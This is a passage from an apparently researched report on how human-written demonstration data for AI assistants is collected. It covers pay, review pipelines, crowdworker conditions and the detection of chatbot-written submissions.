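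After fine-tuning on these records, the GLM-4.5 assistant's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same assistant trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. On other tests of coding and tool use, run without the command-line program in which the students had made their recordings, the average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues illustrate their queries with a five-part assignment to build the board game Gomoku, and AgencyBench contains a Gomoku task with the same stages. If that assignment was among the 78, the AgencyBench score partly reflects memory of a training example.

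In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025), people recorded 312 tasks on a computer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then suggested alternative actions at the steps along the way. Training on the combined data improved the agent's score by 141% in relative terms, and worked better than training on the human recordings alone or simply imitating Claude. This seems a sensible use of a few hundred expensive recordings, because people supplied complete routes to a goal and the model added variety.

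### Whose choices shape a small set?

In a set of 1,000 examples, one person can determine how the model responds to a whole class of prompts. If one researcher had written four of LIMA's 13 refusals, that person would have supplied 0.4% of the examples but 31% of the refusals. A blunt or preachy tone in those four answers would matter far more than in four of InstructGPT's 13,000, where other people's refusals would probably outnumber them.

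The people who select examples have more influence than those who write them. Hundreds of people may have written LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange answers, but a few researchers decided that none could use the first person or be shorter than 1,200 characters. In s1, a preference for long reasoning similarly affected most of the 1,000 examples. Counting the writers, or calculating their effective number, would make such sets look more diverse than they are.

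Dou and Yang (2026) show in *MOSAIC* how much the choice of examples can matter. They fine-tuned two copies of a Llama assistant on about a million tokens each from the same three sources, not much more data than LIMA used. One copy received a random mixture. For the other, an automated agent chose the mixture over five rounds, using the errors from each round to plan the next.

| | Before training | Random mixture | Chosen mixture |
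|---|---|---|---|
| Follows precise instructions | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |
| Refuses harmless requests (OKTest) | 4.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| Gives in to harmful requests (Crescendo attacks) | 91% | 17% | 63% |

The random mixture made the assistant much harder to misuse but also much less useful. The chosen mixture kept it useful but left it fairly easy to misuse. Neither set is better overall, so a developer has to decide which mistakes are worse. Dou and Yang tested only one model and chose examples from existing data instead of commissioning new ones, but a team that writes its own 1,000 examples faces the same decision.

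A developer can check such decisions because training on a small set takes little computation. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 7 hours of processor time to train on their 1,000 examples and 394 hours to train on all 59,000. With the processor time of one large run, a developer could train a separate model on each of several people's selections of 1,000 examples from the same pool, and see which behaviours change depending on who chose the examples.

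## How do pay, time limits and review change what people write?

A person who writes careful answers in one job may write careless ones in another that pays differently, allows less time or has different reviewers. The best causal evidence on these effects comes from *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, in which Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four versions of one writing job. The workers wrote questions for testing models, not example answers for training them.

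### A randomised trial of feedback

Every worker read short passages and wrote two questions about each, with four answer choices per question. Each question had to have only one correct answer but be difficult for someone who had not read the passage carefully. One group received only the instructions. Another also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how a reader would find the right answer and what made the question hard.

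The remaining two groups first took a tutorial with quizzes and trial questions, and those who passed wrote questions in three small rounds. After each round, graders scored the work and the best 80% of writers continued. These writers received a bonus and a message that compared their scores for difficulty and creativity with the average and listed their best, worst and ambiguous questions. In the expert group, researchers did all the grading. In the crowd group, researchers graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the writers to grade the others. Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, only a fifth reached the final round, which produced the questions for the comparison.

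Nangia and colleagues measured difficulty by how much better people did than two existing models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The gaps in the table are in percentage points and cover only questions where everyone who decided the correct answer agreed.

| Group | Questions | Gap, RoBERTa | Gap, UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 1,558 | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 1,534 | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
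| Crowd feedback | 1,600 | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 1,580 | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled both gaps on unanimous questions, although the counts are small. UnifiedQA missed about 20 of 271 such questions from the expert group and 13 of 340 from the instructions-only group. Across all sampled questions, UnifiedQA's gap was no larger for the expert group, because people also found those questions harder and answered 92.8% correctly, compared with 95.9%. The graders' feedback seems to have produced harder questions and more ambiguous ones.

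The written explanations failed because many of them were empty. When Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of these were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Nobody graded the explanations, and workers earned as much for a pasted one as for a thoughtful one. A developer that asks demonstrators to justify their answers should expect similar results unless someone reads the justifications.

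Crowd feedback probably failed because the graders disagreed too much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for their scores and 0.65 for the researchers' scores. Writers who receive inconsistent scores can't tell what to change, and promotions based on those scores depend partly on chance. The crowd's questions became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, and researchers had graded only the first.

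Expert feedback would cost less per question in a larger project. Counting the researchers' time, the price was $4.23 per question, so training and grading added about $3,900 in total. If the same writers had gone on to write 15,000 questions, that sum would have added only 26 cents to each.

The messages may have made people better writers, or the rounds may have removed the weaker ones. Nangia and colleagues did not separate these effects. In either case, the trial supports judging candidates on repeated samples of their writing.

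Writing a question resembles writing an example answer in that both involve composing text to a brief for someone else to judge, and both tempt a tired worker to do the minimum. But these writers had no research to do, because the passage supplied all the facts. The two tasks also differ in purpose, since a test question is useful if models fail it, while an example answer is useful only if it improves the model trained on it. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on each group's questions and tested it on the other groups' questions, no group's questions were clearly better for training, though the sets may have been too small to show a difference.

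### When does higher pay buy better work?

Nangia and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour in every group, so their trial cannot show the effect of pay. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, in which workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more and so were no more motivated than the others. But paying by quota, where workers earn money for completing a set amount, produced better work at lower cost than paying an equivalent price per piece.

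Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers learned, after accepting the job, that everyone would receive an extra dollar. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who heard nothing about extra money. Others could earn the dollar only by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group improved by the same amount, but cost an average of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

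The researchers also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who weren't told the standard. Workers on Mechanical Turk evidently assume that a requester may reject poor work, and try harder when they have more to lose. Ho and colleagues think Mason and Watts saw no improvement because the instructions in those earlier experiments may have told workers how much effort was enough.

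A bonus has to be large enough to notice. In another experiment, a five-cent bonus on top of 50 cents made little difference, but people found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar of bonus. Yin, Chen and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, had found that the size of a bonus alone did not affect quality, but Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that study was already four times the basic pay. Setting the standard for earning the bonus at 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found worked about equally well, but demanding 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

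The effect of bonuses also depends on the task. Bonuses improved proofreading and spotting differences between pictures, where people who spent longer did better. They barely improved handwriting transcription, which workers already did with 95% accuracy. They had no detectable effect on transcribing heavily accented speech, where accuracy was only 75%, because more effort could not help people who were unable to make out the words.

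Extra effort improves only some of the work in a demonstration. With ten more minutes, a writer can correct a date or notice that a source is outdated, but will seldom become able to explain a proof they don't understand. A bonus for accuracy should therefore help most with answers that a competent person can check, while difficult subjects need writers who understand them. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap pilot in which a few people are paid a fixed sum and the quality of their work is plotted against the time they took. For demonstrations, the developer should compare answers to the same prompts, since people spend longer on hard questions and may still answer them worse.

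Other attempts to motivate online workers have had mixed results. In *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, performance pay strongly increased how much work people did. Setting specific goals had no significant effect, and workers told beforehand that the employer expected them to do well produced about 5% less. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* found that raters were more accurate when their pay depended on predicting their peers' answers. That may suit a task with one correct label, but paying writers this way would reward the most conventional answer and discourage them from correcting a common misconception.

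### Where checking facts stops paying

A price per answer hides the hours behind it. The Nation gives the example of a $50 assignment that might take six hours or 16. Suppose a vendor pays $6 for each accepted answer and nothing for a rejected one. If an answer takes $t$ minutes and reviewers reject a fraction $r$, the writer's hourly earnings are

$$E = 6 \times \frac{60}{t} \times (1-r)$$

| Rejection rate | 15 minutes per answer | 40 minutes per answer |
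|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24.00 | $9.00 |
| 5% | $22.80 | $8.55 |
| 25% | $18.00 | $6.75 |
| 50% | $12.00 | $4.50 |

If writers are paid a fixed amount for each accepted answer, someone who spends 40 minutes on each answer and never has one rejected earns less per hour than someone who spends 15 minutes on each and has half rejected. The faster writer would earn less only if reviewers rejected more than 62.5% of their answers.

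As a middle option, a writer can draft for 15 minutes and then check the facts. Suppose 40% of unchecked drafts contain a factual mistake, a check removes it, and reviewers reject another 5% of drafts for unrelated reasons. The more mistakes reviewers catch, the longer a writer can spend checking before it lowers their earnings.

| Mistakes that reviewers catch | Rejection rate without a check | Longest check that pays |
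|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 10.9 minutes |
| Half | 25% | 4.0 minutes |
| A quarter | 15% | 1.8 minutes |
| None | 5% | 0 minutes |

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, a 25-minute check would not be worth a writer's time at this rate of pay. A 40-minute answer would have to pay $16 to match the $24 an hour that a quick writer can earn if nothing is rejected. The vendor could pay the extra $10 as a bonus for answers whose facts an independent checker has confirmed. Judging by Ho and colleagues' experiments, a bonus of that size is large enough for writers to notice.

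Many writers check their facts anyway, out of pride or concern for the reader. The vendor can also give writers a reason to check by dismissing those whose acceptance rate falls below a threshold. But if the threshold is 80%, a writer who thinks only of earnings will check just enough to stay safely above it.

Paying by the hour removes the reward for hurrying, but a cap on paid time can bring it back. Suppose a vendor pays $24 an hour and counts at most 20 minutes per answer. Someone who takes 40 minutes receives $8, or $12 an hour, and any checking they do after the twentieth minute is unpaid. If people can skip prompts, a cap will also lead them to leave the ones that need research to whoever is least aware of the difficulty.

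### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

Most public accounts of time pressure come from raters. In 2023, Bloomberg obtained documents showing that Google's contracted raters sometimes had three minutes to audit an answer, according to OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. These raters assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, though they lacked specialist knowledge. A rater can notice in three minutes that an answer is rude or badly organised, but rarely has time to find and read a state law.

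*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that the problem persisted in 2025. For the report, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, and TechEquity, a labour advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July of that year. Many were raters, but the sample also included writers and AI trainers. Some had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. The organisations recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. The organisations also did not compare the workers' answers with the quality of their output.

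Job titles don't reliably indicate who writes. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes the "super raters" whom the contractor GlobalLogic employed to work on Google's products. One of them, the former teacher Ricardo Levario, graded the model's answers and often rewrote them. If Google trained a model to imitate the rewritten versions, he was also a demonstrator. Super raters earned $20 or more an hour, while generalists started at $16.

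Fraizer also reports that GlobalLogic restricted social chat among its workers during a union campaign, and that it forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting 97% accuracy. These moderators were not writing demonstrations, but such a rule could harm any work that depends on shared conventions. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, by contrast, answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. People who can't ask about a difficult case will handle it in different ways, and a reviewer may mistake their confusion for carelessness.

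Workers often do their training on their own time. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that workers mostly have to train themselves at their own expense. Earlier research reported by TIME found that 250 workers on five platforms spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities, including tests and looking for work. If a vendor doesn't pay people to read a 40-page guide, they have a reason to skim it.

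Unpaid waiting lowers earnings further. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 26% of workers spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce that to $11.76 an hour and give the worker a strong incentive to finish as many tasks as possible when they appear.

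Projects can also end without warning. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen in November 2025 and offered contractors a new one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak, and many had heard that it would last all year. Mercor called the information inaccurate but would not say which details it disputed. The workers labelled data, and the article does not establish whether any of them wrote demonstrations.

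Dzieza reports that Katya took rating work after Mercor cancelled the project on which she wrote ideal answers, and that, fearing this job would vanish too, she kept going until she had to sleep. Someone in that position has good reason to do as many tasks as possible while the work lasts, even if her judgement gets worse as she tires.

Workers may not know how vendors measure their performance either. Dzieza writes that to earn decent money, they have to satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Uncertainty does not always reduce quality. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders worked harder when they did not know the standard, but their only obvious way to protect themselves was to find more mistakes. A demonstrator who suspects that the vendor measures both speed and accuracy may focus on whichever is easier to improve, usually speed.

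### From draft to training set

Review can fix some of the problems that hurried writing causes. Developers seldom publish their full review procedures, but the projects described so far suggest five stages. To show what each stage can catch, suppose a prompt asks when Norway gave all women the vote in national elections, and the draft says 1907. The correct answer is 1913, because the 1907 change covered only women who met a property or income requirement.

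The demonstrator, who writes the draft under the developer's guide, is in the best position to prevent mistakes about a source. Reading it closely while writing takes a minute or two, but anyone who checks later has to find it again. Developers can shorten the later stages by using the guide to ask writers to save their sources.

Software then checks for faults it can detect without understanding the text, such as empty fields, missing formatting, answers that exceed a length limit, and text that repeats another submission. A duplicate check would have found many of the copied explanations in Nangia and colleagues' trial. The wrong date passes these checks because "1907" and "1913" are both correctly formatted.

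Next, a reviewer accepts, edits, returns or rejects the draft. Even a hurried reviewer can fix spelling, tone and missed instructions, because they are visible on the page. But a quick search may turn up 1907 as a milestone for Norwegian women and seem to confirm the draft. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to notice the word "all" and read further. Reviewers face the same incentives as writers. At $3 per review, someone who takes six minutes on each earns $30 an hour, while someone who takes 20 minutes earns $9.

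When a reviewer edits an answer, the prompt stays in the training set with a corrected answer, but the reviewer's style is mixed with the writer's. Rejecting an answer removes the prompt too, so a reviewer who rejects every doubtful answer about history will leave the model with fewer history examples. Returning the draft to the writer takes longest but gives the writer a chance to learn.

After review, an auditor checks a sample of the accepted answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted answers still contain a mistake and the auditor reads 50 answers. The sample will usually contain two to nine mistakes, so the estimated error rate could range from 4% to 18%. Correcting the five mistakes in an average sample would leave 95 in the training set. An audit of this size can reveal a serious problem with the pipeline, but it can't clean the data. It is also a poor test of individual writers, since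 it will include on average only one answer from someone who wrote 20. Vendors may also audit for breaches of the rules, and agencies working for OpenAI have dismissed contractors for using AI, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

Auditors should check the reviewers too. When Nangia and colleagues hired people to answer the finished questions, they included some examples whose answers they already knew, about one in ten. They paid bonuses for getting these right and removed seven people who scored below 50%. These people were choosing answers rather than editing text, but a developer could similarly give reviewers some drafts with known mistakes. The 1907 answer would work well, since a reviewer who corrects its commas but leaves the date is checking only the prose.

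Finally, someone tells the writer what was wrong. This stage is the most likely to prevent the next mistake, but it takes a lot of expert time. Nangia and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to grade each writer's work in a round. A comment like "You gave the year for some women; the question asked about all of them" is more useful than "Factual error." Feedback also has to come while the project is still running, because a writer whose project ends after two days may never learn what the reviewers thought.

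### Writing for the reviewer

Writers learn from reviewers' habits as well as their corrections. Suppose reviewers accept 95% of answers that contain a bulleted list and 80% of equally good answers that don't. If each answer takes 15 minutes and pays $6 when accepted, writers average $22.80 an hour with lists and $19.20 without. Writers who notice the difference will start using lists whether or not the guide mentions them.

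Rejections alone would have a modest effect. If half the drafts contain a list, 54% of the accepted answers will. But if half of the writers who had avoided lists start using them, that share rises to 78%. In the mixture formula, rejection changes only the weights, while feedback and earnings change what each writer produces. Changes in what writers produce can have a much larger effect, and they persist even if a more tolerant reviewer takes over.

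Nangia and colleagues' trial contains signs of this. The possible answers averaged 3.7 words in the instructions-only group, 6.9 in the crowd group and 9.1 in the expert group, although the graders' rubric did not mention length. The rubric did cover whether the wrong answers were distracting, and a full sentence has more room for a subtle error than a single word. General questions such as "Which of the following is true?" were also more common in the expert group, at 15%, than in the instructions-only group, at 3%. The rubric rewarded questions that required close reading, and answering a general question can require comparing every option with the whole passage. Such questions also take almost no thought to write, and they were more common in the expert group even though the rubric included a score for creativity.

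Expert review made the correct answers harder to guess without seeing the question. Given only the passage and the possible answers, RoBERTa chose correctly 69.9% of the time for the instructions-only group and 52.0% for the expert group. But review did not reduce the unwanted clue from the length of the options. A program that used only length chose correctly about 34% of the time for both groups, compared with 25% for guessing.

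Comparing drafts with accepted versions misses part of reviewers' influence, because writers who know what a reviewer likes already include it in their drafts. A developer could detect this influence by assigning writers to reviewers at random and comparing the writers' drafts after several weeks. If one reviewer's writers have begun to use more lists or write longer answers than another's, they probably learned it from the reviewer.

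## How common is it for demonstrators to submit text written by a chatbot?

When a vendor pays by the answer, writers can earn more per hour by using a chatbot to save time. At $6 per accepted answer, someone who spends 15 minutes drafting each one earns at most $24 an hour. Someone who spends five minutes pasting and tidying a chatbot's answer can earn up to $72, and still earns more than $24 unless reviewers reject at least two-thirds of the work. Reviewers probably won't reject that much, because the pasted answers will usually be fluent, complete and neatly laid out.

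Vendors do not publish how many of their demonstrators submit text written by a chatbot. The closest estimates are for people who wrote summaries or survey answers on crowdsourcing sites.

### The first measurements

Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Demonstrators also write summaries, so this task resembles their work more than most crowdsourcing does.

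The researchers trained a classifier to recognise chatbot text among the 46 summaries. They trained it on the 16 original abstracts, 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the task's instructions. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on test examples. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be. The published range of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of threshold. Sampling error widens it to 20–61%.

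The researchers also logged keystrokes, but only to check the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. That is a weak test, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still pass it a third of the time. The classifier also flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, which is better evidence of its accuracy. It could still have missed chatbot text that workers edited heavily, or flagged a summary that someone wrote alone and then asked ChatGPT to polish.

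Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task a month later with 168 people on Prolific. They used three methods to estimate the share of summaries written by a chatbot from the classifier's probabilities, including one that corrected for its known error rates. The estimates ranged from 33% to 35%. The commercial detector GPTZero gave 28.5%. The classifier's results were again consistent with the keystroke data. It flagged 55% of summaries by people who had copied text and 9% of the others.

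The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, which combined three wordings of the instructions with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot. The table shows the estimated rate of chatbot use.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
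| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking people not to use chatbots and also putting an obstacle in their way cut the classifier's estimate of AI use by about 40%. The request alone cut the estimate only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but the share of people who said they had used AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. Another 31 people submitted summaries that were almost certainly synthetic, since they had finished impossibly fast or pasted traces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that the answer would not affect their pay. A vendor that bans chatbots will therefore learn little by asking its writers whether they comply.

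### Better summaries, but more alike

The synthetic summaries were good. The ones the classifier flagged kept 40.1% of the key terms in the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for the rest. In the 2019 study, this measure had closely tracked people's judgements of quality. But the flagged summaries were also much more alike. On a scale of how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share in the same order, they scored 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

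Directly asking people not to use AI also lowered the retention of key terms by 6.2%, even among summaries that the classifier judged human. Undetected chatbot text in the other groups is unlikely to explain this drop. The gap in retention between synthetic and human summaries was only about nine points, so most of the summaries judged human in those groups would have had to be synthetic. The measure rewards reusing the abstract's phrases, which people may have avoided because they knew someone was watching, so the drop could partly reflect more original wording.

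A developer that pays for human text therefore can't use ordinary measures of quality to check that people wrote it. The pasted answers may well score higher, but they aren't independent of one another. Suppose 40 people contribute equally to a demonstrator pool and 12 of them paste everything from the same chatbot. Counting the chatbot as one writer with a 30% share, the effective number of writers falls from 40 to about nine. Hiring more people barely helps, because as long as 30% of the text comes from one chatbot, the effective number cannot exceed about 11.

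### Newer estimates

Later figures vary widely. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to identify synthetic answers in seven surveys. The model flagged an average of 31% of answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024, and 6% in four from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 6%, at least 26% of the later answers were synthetic. But the rate in the 2021 surveys ranged from 1% to 14%, and at 14% the minimum would be 19%.

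In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms. They flagged people who had copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, people who had pasted something for every open question, and people who said they had used AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 83.7% may be organised groups rather than ordinary workers.

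The fall on Prolific from about 30% in 2023 to 8% does not show that people there have stopped using chatbots. Giving an opinion about drones is much easier than summarising a medical paper, and four people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not independently verify who had written what. Demonstrations are usually harder than either task, which gives writers more reason to seek help. But an expert earning $150 an hour has more to lose from dismissal than someone earning $1.25 for a survey.

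Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen what they took to be chatbot text. That figure doesn't measure the share of answers written by chatbots. Some chatbot text probably reaches training sets, since 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train models, and six of the 44 kept suspected answers without marking them. Nine people admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

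### Fraud at data vendors

Reports from inside the vendors show that the problem extends to expert projects, but they don't give a rate. In 2025, Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's models. Spam flooded the programme during 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, according to Landymore's summary of the investigation, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents defined spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The last category suggests that some workers were writing out reasoning, as demonstrators do, rather than only rating answers.

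A former manager said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that another team had once sent 800 spammers to the manager's project. Many were paid anyway. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the work. Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor may remove a lot of spam and still deliver some. Google would have had trouble telling how much spam it received, because the answers that a vendor's checks miss are the ones that look most like honest work.

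Contractors on OpenAI projects described similar behaviour in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). One said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it after losing any sense that the work was worthwhile. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Most of the work Cox describes was rating and reviewing ChatGPT's answers, and a chatbot can write a critique as easily as a demonstration.

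A vendor may not know who is doing the work. Vendors typically check a photo ID, phone number, address and tax details when someone registers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts that have already passed these checks, especially accounts from countries where pay is higher. The registered owner may sell the account or let someone else do the work for a share of the earnings. The person doing the work may be competent, and one who spoke to the reporters claimed skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology. But the screening test, the degree and the record of past work belong to someone else. Outlier, the Scale platform that appeared most often in advertisements for these accounts, says it verifies every contributor and monitors accounts for fraud.

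### Detection and false accusations

A detector that works on essays may fail on short answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on human answers from before 2020 and on answers the researchers generated with several models. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random synthetic submission as more likely to be synthetic than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 when a model wrote the whole answer, and 0.64 to 0.74 when it only polished a person's draft. They scored close to 0.5 when an AI agent completed the entire survey in the style of a particular person.

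Wang and colleagues detected agents by looking for patterns across all of a person's answers. The agents' answers were more uniform in length, seldom very short and slightly closer to the question, and the agents skipped fewer optional questions. When set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, the method caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 100 of 1,000 writers used such an agent, the method would catch about 28 of them and wrongly accuse about 45 honest people.

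The method would probably do worse on demonstrators. Developers give them a style guide and pay them to write complete, relevant answers of a suitable length in the voice of an AI assistant, so a conscientious writer would show most of the signs that gave the agents away. Researchers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they relied most on an AI-like style and fast work, but these signs have similar weaknesses. Experienced writers also work fast, and the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

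Using a chatbot as the detector can be even worse. When Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the answers from 2021. A safer approach was to generate chatbot answers to each question in advance and flag only submissions that closely resembled them. At the strictest setting, this flagged 0.16% of the 2021 answers and 2.1% of the new ones. The method rarely flags human writing but presumably misses most synthetic text.

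*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users recognised AI-written articles accurately, while people who rarely used such tools were poor at it and overconfident. The internal instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since workers would learn what to hide. As a result, an honest writer who is wrongly suspected cannot answer the charge and loses feedback that might have improved the work.

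Companies sometimes ban workers by mistake. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes exposed files in which Scale labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as "mistakenly banned". In memos, Scale had also called for removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which punishes every honest worker there.

Records of how a text was produced are better evidence of chatbot use than its style. Pasting is easy to log, and some vendors already install monitoring software on experts' computers. But people may paste their own drafts from a word processor, and in tests in early 2026 Xu and Malkin found that one AI agent filled in forms without triggering any paste events. When they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. A polite request may work better on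 agents than on people. Claude's agent refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers only.

For expensive demonstrations, a vendor could ask writers to explain a recent answer in a short live conversation. This would check whether they wrote the answer and understood it, and would give anyone accused of using a chatbot a chance to respond. A developer could also let writers use chatbots if they label the help they received, which would remove one reason to lie.

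### What the new assistant learns

In the mixture formula, a chatbot that supplies some of the answers counts as another writer, weighted by its share of them. Suppose the chatbot opens 60% of its answers with a stock phrase that people use 5% of the time. If writers paste 30% of the answers from the chatbot, the phrase will open 21.5% of the new assistant's answers. The share of pasted answers is likely to be highest on difficult prompts, because writers most want help with them, though these are also the prompts the developer most wanted a person to answer.

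Reviewers will probably catch some of the chatbot text. Needless refusals are easy to spot, as are replies like one Zhang and colleagues found in their survey, in which the supposed participant was "glad to assist" but asked what the question was. Stock phrases are more likely to pass because they seem polite. Factual errors are the hardest to notice, and they can do more damage than the writers' own mistakes because a chatbot tends to repeat the same one. Suppose half the human answers to a question are right and the others are all wrong in different ways. If more than a third of all answers contain the same chatbot error, that error becomes the most common answer, and a model trained on these answers will give it when sampled at low temperature.

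Pasted answers can also make the training set more accurate, if the chatbot knows more than the writers do. But the developer could have chosen a model, generated such answers itself for far less money, and recorded which ones were synthetic. It might also have avoided a legal problem. For example, Databricks employees who ignored the ban on AI could have put OpenAI output back into Dolly when the company was trying to avoid it.

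Veselovsky and colleagues warn that synthetic text from crowdworkers may degrade later models, but they did not test this by training a model on their summaries. Evidence from deliberate imitation suggests that even a small amount can matter, since 20 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview were enough to give a base model that system's way of reasoning. To measure the effect of undeclared chatbot text, a developer could collect demonstrations under supervision, replace 10% and then 30% of them with an older chatbot's answers, and train a copy of the same base model on each version. The developer could then count the older chatbot's phrases, refusals and known errors in each copy's output to see how much the copy had absorbed, and count again after preference training to see how much the raters had removed.

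## Which habits of style pass from the writers to the assistant?

If a writer pastes in an answer from a chatbot, its stock phrases come from the chatbot. Stock phrases that people wrote themselves are harder to trace, because each may be one writer's habit or something every writer copied from the guide. The earliest direct evidence comes from people who wrote test questions and sentences before chatbots were common.

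In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether a model trained on crowdworkers' text learns about the workers as well as the task. They used BERT, a small language model that classifies text, and three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. Workers wrote multiple-choice questions for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they wrote sentences that a given sentence implied, contradicted or left open.

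When Geva and colleagues gave the model the identity of each example's writer, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance. The model could also identify the most productive CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone, scoring 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored less than 0.5 for the top five writers of MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

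Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for five groups of these writers than for random selections of the same size. These groups had written few questions, and results on the other datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets but hardly changed on MNLI. The gains on the question datasets evidently came from information about the writer that the model had lacked.

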